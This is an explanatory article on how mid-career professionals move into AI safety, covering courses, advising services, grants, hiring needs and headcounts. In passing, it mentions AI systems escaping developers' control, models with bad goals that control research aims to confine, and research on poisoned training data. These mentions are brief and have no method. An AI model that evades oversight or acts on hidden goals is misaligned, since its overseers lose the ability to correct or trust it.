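# Retraining programs and transition grants for experienced professionals entering AI safety

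## Moving into AI safety in mid-career: the work, the people and the kinds of help

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such harms include AI systems escaping their developers' control, people using AI to make weapons, and companies or governments using it to seize power. The field was tiny until about 2020 and has grown quickly since. Courses, career advisers, grants and recruitment services have grown with it to help people move in from other occupations. Much of that help goes to students and recent graduates, but some is for people with established careers, such as software engineers, lawyers and civil servants who now want to work on the risks of AI.

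### What the work is, and who does it

Technical researchers study AI models and look for ways to make them safer. Some run evaluations, placing a model in a test environment to find out what it can do and what it tends to do. Others work on interpretability, trying to explain a model's behavior by examining the inside of its neural network. Still others work on control, developing ways to monitor, confine and shut down models to limit the damage even if a model has bad goals. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists many such methods.

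AI governance is the part of the field that deals with laws, policies, standards and institutions. People in it draft testing standards, work out who should be liable when a model causes harm, and press for agreements between countries. Some work at AI companies, which write their own policies for assessing the dangers of new models. Security specialists protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

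Jobs in operations, communications, policy and government don't require the ability to train a neural network. Operations staff do work that any organization needs, such as hiring, keeping the accounts and finding an office. Communications staff deal with the press and explain the risks to the public. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a 2026 interview on its podcast that many of the organizations it surveys name operations among their biggest shortages. He called communications another huge bottleneck and saw a continuing need for people in policy and government.

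The employers are AI companies, government bodies, universities, and a large number of nonprofits and think tanks. Most are small. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, spoke to hiring managers at more than ten of them. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes them as having fewer than 50 staff and salaries that cannot compete with those of big technology companies.

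Nobody knows exactly how many people work in AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A 2025 count reached 1,100, with about 600 at technical organizations and 500 at governance, advocacy and other non-technical ones. The largest employer in that count was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with roughly 75 people. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 is likely an undercount, because it leaves out organizations that do not describe their work as AI safety, and estimates the true figure at a few thousand. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

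Safety staff at the AI companies are particularly hard to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. The total is loose because the company figures, which range from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI, don't share a definition of safety work. Still, the 2025 count had only about 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Either Olson used a much broader definition or the earlier count missed many people.

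### Who counts as experienced

An experienced professional is someone with roughly five or more years of work experience. Programs also use the terms "mid-career" and "senior", and their thresholds differ. But employers care about what a person can do unsupervised, and years of experience are an unreliable guide to that.

A recent machine learning PhD graduate who has never held a job outside a university is a beginner by years of employment, and a program for mid-career people might well turn her away. Yet the hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact wanted a strong track record, and accepted either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as proof of one. A research team could reasonably prefer her to an engineer with a decade in industry, though she would not be a reasonable choice for finance director.

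A manager with 20 years in government meets any requirement for years of experience, but employers may discount those years. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 interview study of people trying to enter the field, had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government. Several people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to fit. She replied that public health staff constantly design responses to new problems with too little information, which AI policy work also requires.

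Some experienced professionals have skills that match no existing job in the field. One participant in the same study had about 15 years of senior experience in digital products, but the organizations they approached could not identify a use for those skills. AI safety organizations seldom treat product management as a separate job, though it is a recognized profession in the technology industry.

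Interviewees in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, which concerns managers, operations staff and other generalists, treated seniority as a proxy for variety of background and familiarity with the world outside the field, both of which organizations lack. On that view, the five-year threshold is a convenient way for programs to decide whom to invite, but a poor guide to whom employers will want.

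### The steps of a move

A typical move has five steps: learn the subject, choose a direction, produce evidence of ability, apply, and start work. People often repeat steps or take them out of order, and each form of help is more useful at some steps than others.

A newcomer can begin with BlueDot Impact's free 90-minute introduction and go on to a part-time course of 25 to 40 hours, usually alongside a job. Learners gain knowledge of AI and what people in AI safety call context, a working familiarity with the field's arguments and organizations. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* draws on conversations with dozens of experienced people at conferences and names a lack of context as the least obvious reason candidates are rejected early, even when they have the right skills.

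Choosing a direction is hard for experienced people because several routes may be open to them, and each leaves some of their experience unused. A lawyer might draft legislation at a think tank, work on internal policy at an AI company, or run the contracts and hiring of a research group. One-to-one advising helps with this choice. 80,000 Hours offers it free, and Successif, a nonprofit for mid-career professionals, specializes in moves into AI work. Group planning programs take several people through the decision together.

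Producing evidence of ability takes the most time. A policy candidate might publish a memo on a technical question, and an engineer might build a working tool for testing models. One interviewee in *New talent is coming to AI safety* built evaluation software at night and on weekends without pay. Another, with ten years in product work, was advised to build something but found nobody who could say what kind of project would count or who to build it with. Transition grants are most useful at this step because they replace a salary for a set period, giving people time for this work. Research fellowships also produce evidence, but their usual format suits people at the start of a career. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 post that favors recruiting in mid-career, calls it unreasonable to expect an established person to quit a job and take a large pay cut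 for three months with no guaranteed job afterward.

Matching services help with applications by introducing specific candidates to employers who need people. Less help is available once a person has a job. Successif's training modules, which it announced in 2023, were an exception because they were open to people already in AI roles as well as to those still looking.

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups that a few people in Cambridge started in 2021, when they wanted to work on AI safety but could find no courses. It says it later added grants and help with finding work because training was not enough.

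Estimates of how long a move takes vary widely. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people without an AI background can get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes a move into an operations role in AI policy within three months, with the help of community contacts and volunteer work. The writer called it the hardest job of their life, and began looking for a new project after it ended. Others describe much slower moves. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) wrote that talented professionals had spent months learning, networking and volunteering just to reach the starting line. A senior professional in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a single post managing a small team.

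Neither group is a fair sample. People who moved fast write encouraging posts about it, while most participants in the interview study came forward after reading an earlier article on how hard it is to enter the field. Moving in two or three months is evidently possible, but it would be risky to plan household finances around it.

### Why a few philanthropists pay

Most of this help is free to the user, and a small number of philanthropic funders pay for most of it. This is partly because of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then do it. Its early donors gave heavily to global health, but many members later concluded that AI posed a greater danger and that few people were working on it. Todd, who spent years building the movement, told 80,000 Hours that one advantage of a community interested in doing good generally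 is that its members can switch causes when a more pressing one appears. A large part of the community did switch, and it continued to give career advice and make grants in the new field.

The usual ways of paying for training also suit this field poorly. A nonprofit with 30 staff cannot train ten candidates in order to hire one. Someone about to take a pay cut is unlikely to pay tuition. If the work succeeds, the benefit goes to the public, and schools have no way to charge the public for it.

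The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports organizations that run courses and advising, and it has a grant program for individuals who are changing careers. Because so much of the field's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a change in its priorities can affect what help is available.

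### The case for experienced recruits, and the objections

Successif made the case for recruiting mid-career professionals in 2023, when it shifted the focus of most of its advising to AI. It argued from short timelines, which are forecasts that dangerous AI systems could arrive within years rather than decades. If time is short, the field should look for people who can do the job without years of study first. Successif added that mid-career people have had longer to learn to manage others, bring networks and useful comparisons from their old fields, and can mentor the younger people who make up much of the workforce.

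In his 80,000 Hours interview, Todd sharpened the argument about time by comparing a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government. He guessed that the second person might be able to help ten or even a hundred times as much. A person's ability to help rises with experience, while the value of each extra helper falls as more people start paying attention to AI. He thinks the best year to aim for is where those two curves cross. A student's ability is still rising steeply, so it makes sense for a student to prepare for the early 2030s or later. An established professional gains less from waiting and can concentrate on the possibility of very capable AI arriving around 2028 to 2030. This reasoning doesn't depend on the exact multipliers, only on the gap being large.

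Much depends on how quickly an outsider becomes useful. Several interviewees in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior person could learn enough context for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years or decades to develop. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests even less preparation, perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop. A commenter on that proposal doubted this would be enough, except perhaps for operations staff. The commenter also defended some of the obstacles to entry, arguing that they select for committed people, but conceded that family obligations stop committed people too. These are all opinions, and the answer surely differs by job, since an accountant can be useful in the first week but someone who has to tell a minister which AI risks matter most cannot.

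The mentoring argument needs a similar qualification. MATS, a fellowship program that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations were short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. That is a shortage of experience, as Successif said, but specifically of research experience. Someone who has managed engineers for 15 years can teach a junior researcher a great deal about running a project but may not be able to judge whether an experiment is worth running.

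A plainer objection is that established professionals cost more to fund. They usually have a higher salary to replace than graduates do, and often a family to support. At least three interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while responsible for their families. BlueDot Impact's grants for leaving a job run from $20,000 to $200,000, and the money for one award near the top of that range could support several students instead. The expense is worth it if Todd is even roughly right about the difference in usefulness, and if the person finds a job that uses their experience.

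Senior jobs in AI safety are scarce. An organization of 30 people needs one head of operations, and once it has a good one it may not need another for years. Growth creates new posts, but a field of a few thousand people has far fewer of them than the industries the candidates come from. Experienced people can apply for junior posts instead, but that means a further pay cut and leaves much of their experience unused. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 professionals, seven of whom had reached a point where continuing to try no longer felt sustainable.

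## Part-time courses for working professionals

In a cohort course, a small group meets on a schedule, usually with a facilitator who leads the discussion. Several nonprofits run free cohort courses on AI safety. Most take around five hours a week, so a person can finish one without leaving a job.

### From application to certificate

Applicants fill in a written form, and an impressive career is not enough to get in. BlueDot Impact said in April 2026 that it had rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications and accepted people with modest job titles who were already active in the field. It looks for people who have started to act, for example by applying for jobs, going to events, writing or building something. It also uses the form to judge how applicants will behave in live discussions. At that time it rejected more than half the applicants to AGI Strategy,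 its introductory course, and about 75 percent of applicants to its governance course. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) BlueDot believed most of the rejected governance applicants had picked the wrong course. It tells people who want training in corporate compliance or AI ethics to look elsewhere.

After admission, participants list when they are free, and the organizers group people whose hours overlap, so BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has no fixed meeting time. BlueDot runs many groups across time zones, each with about eight participants. AI Safety Collab, which runs an introductory course through local groups in Europe and beyond, uses groups of five to ten. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, also tries to group people by experience in its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*. This matters to experienced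 participants because a lawyer of 15 years and a second-year student will want to discuss different things.

Each week, participants spend two or three hours, sometimes more, on reading and written exercises, then join a two-hour video call. The facilitator answers questions, challenges assumptions and connects the reading to current work in the field. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer's account, reports that the calls brought out disagreements within the field and made the material stick in a way that solo reading did not. The schedule also kept the engineer going through a busy few weeks.

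Courses differ most in how they end. Participants in the Center for AI Safety's course spend the last four weeks on a personal project, with a weekly check-in, and then share it with the others. They earn a certificate by attending the discussions and submitting the project. BlueDot gives a certificate for completing the course. Its technical course ends with a one-page plan, and people who want to do a project apply separately.

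A self-paced course teaches some of the same material without the group. The Center for AI Safety offers one on Coursera, which *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes as a three-module, abridged and updated version of its textbook. BlueDot publishes the AGI Strategy readings online for anyone to use, and says people apply for access to the other participants and to its grants and advising.

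A university degree takes years, and examiners test what the student has learned. Universities also run short courses, such as the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence for Policy Makers (online)*, which has six live four-hour sessions and requires 75 percent attendance and a final project for its certificate. The Oxford course is about as long as a BlueDot course, but its sessions fall on weekday afternoons, when most professionals are at work. Full-time bootcamps take people away from their jobs for weeks and drill them in practical skills. ARENA, for example, trains people in machine learning engineering for safety research. BlueDot's intensive format comes closest to a bootcamp, at five to seven hours a day for five or six days, but the total hours are the same as in the part-time version.

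### BlueDot's courses and growth

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups held in Cambridge in 2021. By 2022, the groups' organizers had set up an organization and a first AI safety course with 400 participants. According to BlueDot's *About us*, it added AI governance and biosecurity courses in 2023, when it trained 900 people and moved to London. It trained 3,500 in 2024, began running courses every month in 2025, and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. The total has passed 10,000, so more than half of these people joined in 2025 or 2026. BlueDot uses the same figure for its alumni and for everyone who has taken a course, so it is not a reliable count of people who finished one.

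BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow to 50 staff over the next 12 months. It explained the ambition behind this growth in *Startup studio*, published when it had five staff and had raised $34 million. BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the number needs to reach 100,000 by 2030. Even if everyone who has taken a BlueDot course had entered the field, they would make up about a tenth of that target.

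BlueDot Impact says most people begin with its AGI Strategy course and then specialize in technical AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity. The course takes 25 hours, over five days or five weeks, and covers how soon AGI might arrive, what could go wrong, and which proposals might improve the outcome. BlueDot designed it for experts in policy, security, operations or engineering who want to redirect their skills, people already heading for technical or governance jobs who want the strategic picture first, and newcomers who are serious about making a large change. Most experienced professionals fit the first group. Participants should leave with an opinion about which threats matter most and a next step to take.

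### What the technical course teaches

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a 30-hour course for researchers, engineers and technically able people early in their careers. Applicants need only a basic understanding of how companies train large language models, which they can get from a two-hour self-paced course. As of May 2026, the course had six units.

The first unit, *The technical challenge with AI*, introduces the problem. The second covers training safer models and takes about three and a half hours before the discussion. *Technical AI Safety*, a participant's summary of the 2025 course, lists the main methods: filtering the training data, training a model on human ratings of its answers, and training it to follow a written set of principles. The participant also studied the limits of these methods, including through Anthropic research on how a small amount of poisoned data can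 affect models of any size.

In unit three, on evaluations, participants learn why current benchmarks are insufficient and how to design a test for a model's worst behavior. They then choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour studying how that company tests its models.

The fourth unit covers interpretability, with a 35-minute introduction followed by two hours on how researchers practice it. In unit five, participants assume that some AI will be harmful and work out how to limit the damage. One exercise covers breaking the "kill chain", a security term for the series of steps an attacker has to complete. In the last unit, participants spend nearly two hours choosing a focus and another hour writing the one-page plan, and they get lists of jobs and fellowships to apply for.

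Graduates of the course should be able to read a company's safety tests critically, explain how the main techniques differ, and say which one they want to work on. The software engineer said the course gave them a working overview of subjects they had not seriously engaged with before. But the course spends at most two hours on any single item, which is far too little to learn to do interpretability research. The engineer started an interpretability project afterward.

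For people who want to do that kind of work, BlueDot Impact runs a follow-up called the *Technical AI Safety Project*, or Project Sprint. Participants spend 25 hours on a research or engineering project, attend a one-hour check-in each week, and publish a write-up that employers can read. BlueDot has published some of the results from January 2026 on its blog. Ivan Wiryadi tested whether probes trained by other researchers to detect high-stakes conversations still worked after he translated the test conversations into Indonesian. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On one model, their score fell from 0.905 to 0.896, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He concluded that the change of language mattered less than the gap between the artificial conversations used in training and more natural ones. Tristan von Busch studied a model that reasons internally without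 writing out its steps, and found that its intermediate answers sometimes shifted from wrong to right as it reasoned.

Both projects extended published experiments, which is a sensible way to get a result in five weeks. BlueDot named both among the best submissions, so most participants will produce something more modest.

### What the governance course teaches

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is longer, at about 40 hours, because each of its six units has four or five hours of preparation. Teaching Fellows who work in AI governance lead the discussions. The course is for technical people curious about policy, professionals from fields such as law, diplomacy and national security, and people deciding what to do next. In April 2026 BlueDot required *AGI Strategy* or an equivalent background, but it no longer requires participants to take another of its courses first.

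As of May 2026, participants began by learning to judge claims about AI. They read work by METR, which tests how capable AI models are, and Epoch, which tracks trends in AI. They also studied a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and its safety tests, and then practiced writing briefings. The next unit covered who holds power over AI and when they can be influenced, and included a mapping exercise.

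In unit three, participants compared competing proposals for how the world should handle advanced AI. BlueDot strongly recommended an optional follow-up exercise in which they argued against their own position. In unit four, they considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would speed up AI research and so produce still better AI systems. They spent over two hours on the idea and an hour on an exercise about how to govern during one.

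Unit five covered questions on which experts disagree, such as whether companies should keep publishing model weights as models become more capable and who, if anyone, should slow down development. BlueDot had marked three of the five questions, including the prospects for international governance, as work in progress. In the last unit, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, participants considered where they could be useful.

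By the end of the course, a participant should be able to brief a colleague on a new model, compare a policy proposal with its alternatives and defend a view of it. The course does not teach how to get a bill through a legislature or how a particular regulator works, and BlueDot notes that it includes no full-time research placement. A civil servant or lobbyist may already know how legislatures and regulators work, in which case the course adds knowledge of AI to skills they have built over years. A software engineer will still need to learn how government works.

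### Other part-time programs

The Center for AI Safety's course is longer than any of BlueDot's. It has nine weeks of group study and four of project work, at about five hours a week, or roughly 65 hours in total. Participants need no technical knowledge. The course connects AI risk to older subjects such as safety engineering and game theory, which should help people who know one of those subjects from another industry. The center has recruited directly from the professions. Edson (2025) invited both academics and practitioners to a cohort that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, in a message to a political science mailing list titled *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*.

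The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a 12-week course for people who already work in US policy. It takes five hours a week and is open to executive branch and congressional staff, military personnel and think-tank researchers. Participants do not need to be working on AI yet. Topics include how developers build general-purpose AI, the chips and energy it needs, its effects on national security, and federal and state proposals to regulate it. The group meets on a weekday evening, and people can attend online or at GovAI's office in Washington, D.C.

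Getting into the program takes more effort than getting into most courses, and finishing it is harder. For the 2026 program, GovAI asked for a resume, short biographical answers, two verbal reasoning questions and a video of about seven minutes, and then interviewed selected candidates. To list the program on a resume, participants must attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a policy memo or op-ed, and pass an interview-based exam. Employers can learn more from this than from a certificate of completion because someone has tested the participant's knowledge.

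The program is small. Sixteen people completed an earlier remote version in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and 90 percent of those who answered a survey would strongly recommend it. That is a good sign about the teaching, but it doesn't show whether the program helped participants' careers. GovAI's full-time fellowships last three months and received 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 places. For summer 2026, GovAI planned a new fellowship track for people with experience in operations, communications, events or fundraising, but participants would still need three months away from their jobs.

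SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offers research experience without a career break. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a remote program in which participants work with a mentor for five to 20 hours a week over three months, then present their results at a Demo Day attended by AI safety organizations. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects and was open to everyone from undergraduates to professionals. Mentors came from Google DeepMind, the think tank RAND, the UK AI Security Institute and many universities.

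Each mentor chooses their own participants, so the chances of getting in vary a great deal. In fall 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the acceptance rates for that round:

- People who applied to one or two projects had a 13 percent chance of getting into any of them.
- Three to five applications brought a 20 percent chance.
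- Six to ten brought a 33 percent chance.

Applying widely helps, but someone who sends eight applications is only about two and a half times as likely to be accepted as someone who sends one or two, and those who send more may also be stronger or keener candidates. Experienced applicants can do better by looking for a mentor who needs their expertise. Some projects call for law or economics, and SPAR warns that brilliant applicants often fail because their skills don't match the project.

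| Program | Run by | Hours | Price | Selection | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | BlueDot Impact | 25, over 5 days or 5 weeks | Free | Written application; over half rejected in April 2026 | Professionals redirecting their skills, people heading for safety jobs, serious newcomers |
| Technical AI Safety | BlueDot Impact | 30, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Free | Written application | Researchers, engineers, technical people early in their careers |
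| Frontier AI Governance | BlueDot Impact | About 40, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Free | Written application; about 75% rejected in April 2026 | Technical people, policy and legal professionals, people choosing a next step |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society | Center for AI Safety | About 65, over 13 weeks | Free | Application | Anyone; no technical knowledge needed |
| US AI Policy Program | GovAI | About 60, over 12 weeks | Free | Written answers, video and interview | US government staff and think-tank researchers |
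| SPAR | SPAR | About 65 to 260, over 3 months | No fee listed | Individual mentors choose | Students and professionals who want research experience |

Meeting times can make a part-time course impractical for people with jobs. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) runs free *AI Policy Clinics* that take about six hours a week, but the groups meet on Monday and Friday mornings, US Eastern time. An American with an office job would need a manager's permission to attend, while a European could join in the late afternoon. People who have already taken an introductory course have fewer options. *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* describes one course for them, with eight weekly sessions and two to four hours of reading for each.

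### Context Week

Courses teach the arguments well enough, but outsiders also lack context that is harder to put in a reading list, such as which ideas insiders have already rejected and where a newcomer would be useful. In late summer 2026, BlueDot Impact held an event to test whether it could teach this context directly. Its post *Can you teach context?* describes the event as an experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

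BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* brought 24 people to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, from August 31 to September 3. Some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. They read primary sources on what AI can do and what might go wrong, discussed them in small groups, and debated positions the organizers assigned. They also wrote about futures they would like to see and compared strategies for responding to advanced AI. Between sessions they talked one-to-one with facilitators and people working in the field. Each participant drafted a career memo setting out their options, open questions and possible next steps, and got feedback on their plans.

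Much of this resembles the weekly courses, with the addition of conversations and several days spent with people who knew the field. A group of 24 is large enough to show whether such a program runs well and whether people leave with clearer plans, but too small to show whether the week changes careers, particularly since some participants had already made the move. The format is also harder to fit around a job than its length suggests, because the four days ran from Monday to Thursday and anyone from outside the area had to travel. The Lateral Workshop, a similar event for professionals announced in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, took place in Berkeley the following week from Friday to Sunday, so participants could attend with a single day of leave.

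### Whether 30 hours can redirect a career

BlueDot Impact advertises its courses as a way to build a career in AI safety quickly. In late 2025, it promised that participants in its *AI Governance* course would learn to analyze AI risks and design policy interventions in less than 30 hours. The claim is hard to believe if taken literally, because about four working days is too little time to learn to design good policy.

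The claim is more reasonable for someone who can already do the job. A head of operations knows how to run payroll and hire people, and a legislative aide knows how bills pass. They lack knowledge of AI safety and contacts in the field, and a 30-hour course can provide a fair amount of both. It can also change what a person wants to do. The software engineer had read about AI safety before taking the technical course, but chose a new project because of one unit on interpretability.

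BlueDot's course may mostly select people who would have moved into AI safety anyway. BlueDot's admissions policy supports this view. It favors applicants who are already applying for jobs, writing or meeting people in the field, and advises others to consider whether they will act on the course within six months. BlueDot reports how many graduates find roles it calls impactful within six months of finishing. If it is good at choosing people who will act quickly, that figure would be high even if the course taught them nothing. BlueDot also looks for promising participants during the technical course and introduces them to hiring managers, so some who get jobs may do so more because of the introduction than because of the 30 hours of study.

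Sorting is useful in itself. A small employer with hundreds of applicants benefits when someone else has spent weeks watching a candidate argue and write. Participants also sort themselves, and BlueDot lists testing one's interest as one reason to take the governance course. A professional who learns over six weeks of evenings that she dislikes the work has avoided a much bigger mistake. But if sorting is most of the benefit, longer courses would add little, and the people most worth reaching would be those who would not have applied on their own.

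Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much each one explains depends on the occupation. For operations, communications and much policy work, a capable person could plausibly learn the subject in 30 hours. Even there, BlueDot has not settled on the right length. Under its courses' earlier name, AI Safety Fundamentals, it offered the *AI Governance Course*, which ran for 12 weeks at about five hours a week, and a shorter version, the *AI Governance Fast-Track*, which took 15 hours over five days. The current governance course takes 40 hours.

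Technical research takes much longer to learn, and BlueDot points its graduates toward projects and competitive fellowships. An engineer might take the technical course part-time, spend five weeks on the Project Sprint, and then work on a SPAR project for ten hours a week. The engineer could do all of this while employed, in about 190 hours over nearly six months, and would finish with two pieces of research to show an employer.

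## One-to-one career advising

A career adviser talks privately with one person, helps them choose a direction and plans the move with them. This differs from a course, which gives everyone the same reading and leaves each participant to work out what to do next.

Career advising is similar to coaching, mentoring and recruitment. A coach helps clients pursue their own goals and doesn't need to know the client's field. A mentor has usually done the work the other person wants to do, and passes on experience. A recruiter fills posts for an employer, while a career adviser works for the candidate and has to know the field well enough to judge which jobs that candidate could get and do well. In practice, organizations mix these roles and their names. In *How do you decide who to advise?*, the head of advising at 80,000 Hours mentioned that the organization used to call its advising "coaching".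 In 2023, Successif called its advisers "mentors" and had them use coaching techniques to address clients' doubts.

### From application to introductions

Successif advises only mid-career and senior professionals. It has asked for at least five years of professional experience, generally not counting years spent on a PhD. According to Successif's *Application Scorer*, an advertisement for a part-time contractor, the contractor scores each application against a weighted rubric, notes any dealbreakers and recommends an advising track. The contractor doesn't have to be an expert, and someone who has taken a course in AI safety could do the work. An applicant with an unusual background should explain why it is relevant, because the first reader may not see the connection.

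The early sessions focus on choosing a direction, and Successif has used two frameworks for this. One is ikigai, a Japanese word for a reason for living. The adviser asks what the person loves, what they are good at, what they could be paid for and what the world needs, then looks for work that fits all four. The other comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who suggested that people build on their aptitudes, the kinds of work they could become exceptionally good at, instead of aiming for a particular job. Successif gives the example of an experienced project manager who could use a talent for keeping people focused at an organization that tests AI models.

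Next, the adviser compares the person's experience with what the target jobs require and picks out the gaps worth filling. Successif's *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation*, a post drawn from its advising sessions, warns against studying too much. Taking another course feels safer than applying for jobs or approaching strangers, so people can use it to put those things off. The warning applies to anyone tempted to do every available course and research project before applying for a job.

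Successif prefers small pieces of real work, such as writing an op-ed, replicating a research paper, freelancing or volunteering. These let people find out whether they like the job and give employers something to look at. One advisee offered four organizations help with managing people and evaluating their impact, in commitments ranging from a single two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months. None had advertised for help, and the advisee approached each one with an offer fitted to its needs. This eventually led to a seat on an AI safety organization's advisory board. Few beginners could have done this, because it required skills that managers would trust a stranger to have.

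When an advisee starts applying, the adviser comments on their application materials and runs mock interviews. Successif says that one opening can attract hundreds of applicants, sometimes more than a thousand, so its advisers also prepare people for rejection. One advisee set monthly targets of five rejections and five unanswered LinkedIn messages. Targets like these keep people applying even when most of their attempts fail.

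Advisers also make introductions and help people prepare for conferences. Successif thinks that getting to know people in the field works much better than sending 20 applications for crowded posts. One advisee talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role, and credited those conversations with the referral that led to it. Others needed only a few conversations. Advisers do not network or write applications on advisees' behalf, and Successif does not guarantee anyone a job.

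Successif describes its advising as a continuing relationship that can last for weeks or months. The post draws on more than 400 sessions with more than 200 people, an average of about two each. Some people must have had many more, so others probably had only one.

### Successif's turn to AI

Successif began in May 2022 as EA (effective altruism) Pathfinder. It aimed to reach established professionals who shared the movement's values but did not work on the problems the movement considered most important. Successif thought existing career advice, including much of what 80,000 Hours published, was mostly for young people. At first it covered AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change, animal welfare, and global health and development.

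Among 102 former advisees, 44 had expressed an interest in global health and development when they applied, and 38 in AI safety (they could choose more than one area). But in late 2023, Successif reserved most of its one-to-one sessions for people who wanted to work on AI risk. It cited rapid progress in AI and growing political interest, and noted that more organizations now offered career help to mid-career people. People interested in other causes could still join its workshops and peer-support groups, and Successif said it might refer them elsewhere.

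The narrower focus let Successif study a single job market in depth. Its staff read organizations' strategy documents, interviewed people working in AI, and followed legal, political and technical developments. From this they built a database of the types of jobs they believed could do most to reduce catastrophic risk. For each type, they recorded:

- the tasks and the skills required
- the organizations where someone in the role could make the most difference
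- common interview questions
- a way to assess whether a candidate would suit the work.

Experienced outsiders lack this kind of context. A lawyer can find advertised legal jobs without help but would struggle to tell which ones have much to do with catastrophic risk.

Successif published only part of the database, saying it wanted to avoid helping people who did not care about impact get the same jobs. Withholding interview questions makes some sense, because an employer learns little from a rehearsed answer, though that is also true when the candidate rehearsed with a Successif adviser. There is less reason to withhold the list of valuable roles, because committed people whom Successif has not admitted could use it too, and some might find their profession on it.

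### The obstacles advisers see

The people Successif advises often don't know where to start. They send a few applications, have a few introductory calls, and lose heart when nothing comes of them. Successif tells them to expect a longer search, particularly if their expertise is unusual, because fewer jobs will fit it.

Self-doubt is also common. People who were the expert in their last job feel that they know nothing or are too old to change fields. Some feel guilty about disrupting their families or leaving longtime colleagues. In 2023, Successif also listed practical worries about taking a pay cut, moving to another city, and losing autonomy in a more junior job.

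Successif noticed that women, who made up 43 of those 102 advisees, often applied for jobs below their level and played down their accomplishments in interviews. It started workshops for women in response, and its preliminary evaluation suggested that participants became better at describing what they had done.

Advisers spend much of their time on what Successif calls giving permission, which means telling people that it is all right to leave a corporate job, turn down an offer that others are pressing on them, or write to someone they admire. Successif says that a surprisingly high proportion of people just need someone to say yes. This is plausible and would explain how one or two conversations could help. But people who sign up for career advice are more likely than most to be stuck on a decision, so the proportion among experienced professionals in general is probably lower.

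Some of the doubts are accurate. Successif's own list includes a lack of suitable jobs, which encouragement cannot fix. The digital product specialist in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had this problem. An adviser has to distinguish people in that position from people who are underselling a skill that employers want. People who lack suitable jobs to apply for may need to change roles or give up on the field, and would only lose more time by applying with greater confidence.

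Changing roles works for some people. Successif reports that a school principal with project management experience received an offer to become a research manager at an AI governance think tank. A technical AI safety organization offered an engineer a communications job, and a digital designer became a project director at an organization working on AI alignment. Successif chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such moves are. Other advisees kept the same occupation, such as product manager or machine learning engineer, and changed only their employer.

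### Taking another job first

Successif sometimes steers people toward a job outside AI safety. In 2023, it gave the example of someone who hopes to audit AI systems for catastrophic risks. An adviser might first help them get an auditing job unrelated to those risks, rather than trying to place them in a top post right away. There they would improve their auditing skills and build a track record, which would make them a stronger candidate when a suitable AI safety job opened and help them do that job better. Successif makes an exception for people who already have a direct route to a job where they would have more impact.

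This advice has practical advantages. The first employer pays for the training, so the person keeps a salary and doesn't need a grant. Auditing skills also remain useful if the person later chooses other work. And because senior jobs in AI safety are scarce, many people will have to wait for one anyway.

The main drawback is time, since a detour of two or three years is hard to reconcile with Successif's belief in short timelines. Someone who took a two-year stepping-stone job in October 2026 would start looking for the job they were aiming for in late 2028, after the start of the period that Benjamin Todd advises established professionals to plan for. They might also never look, because by then they may have had a promotion and a raise.

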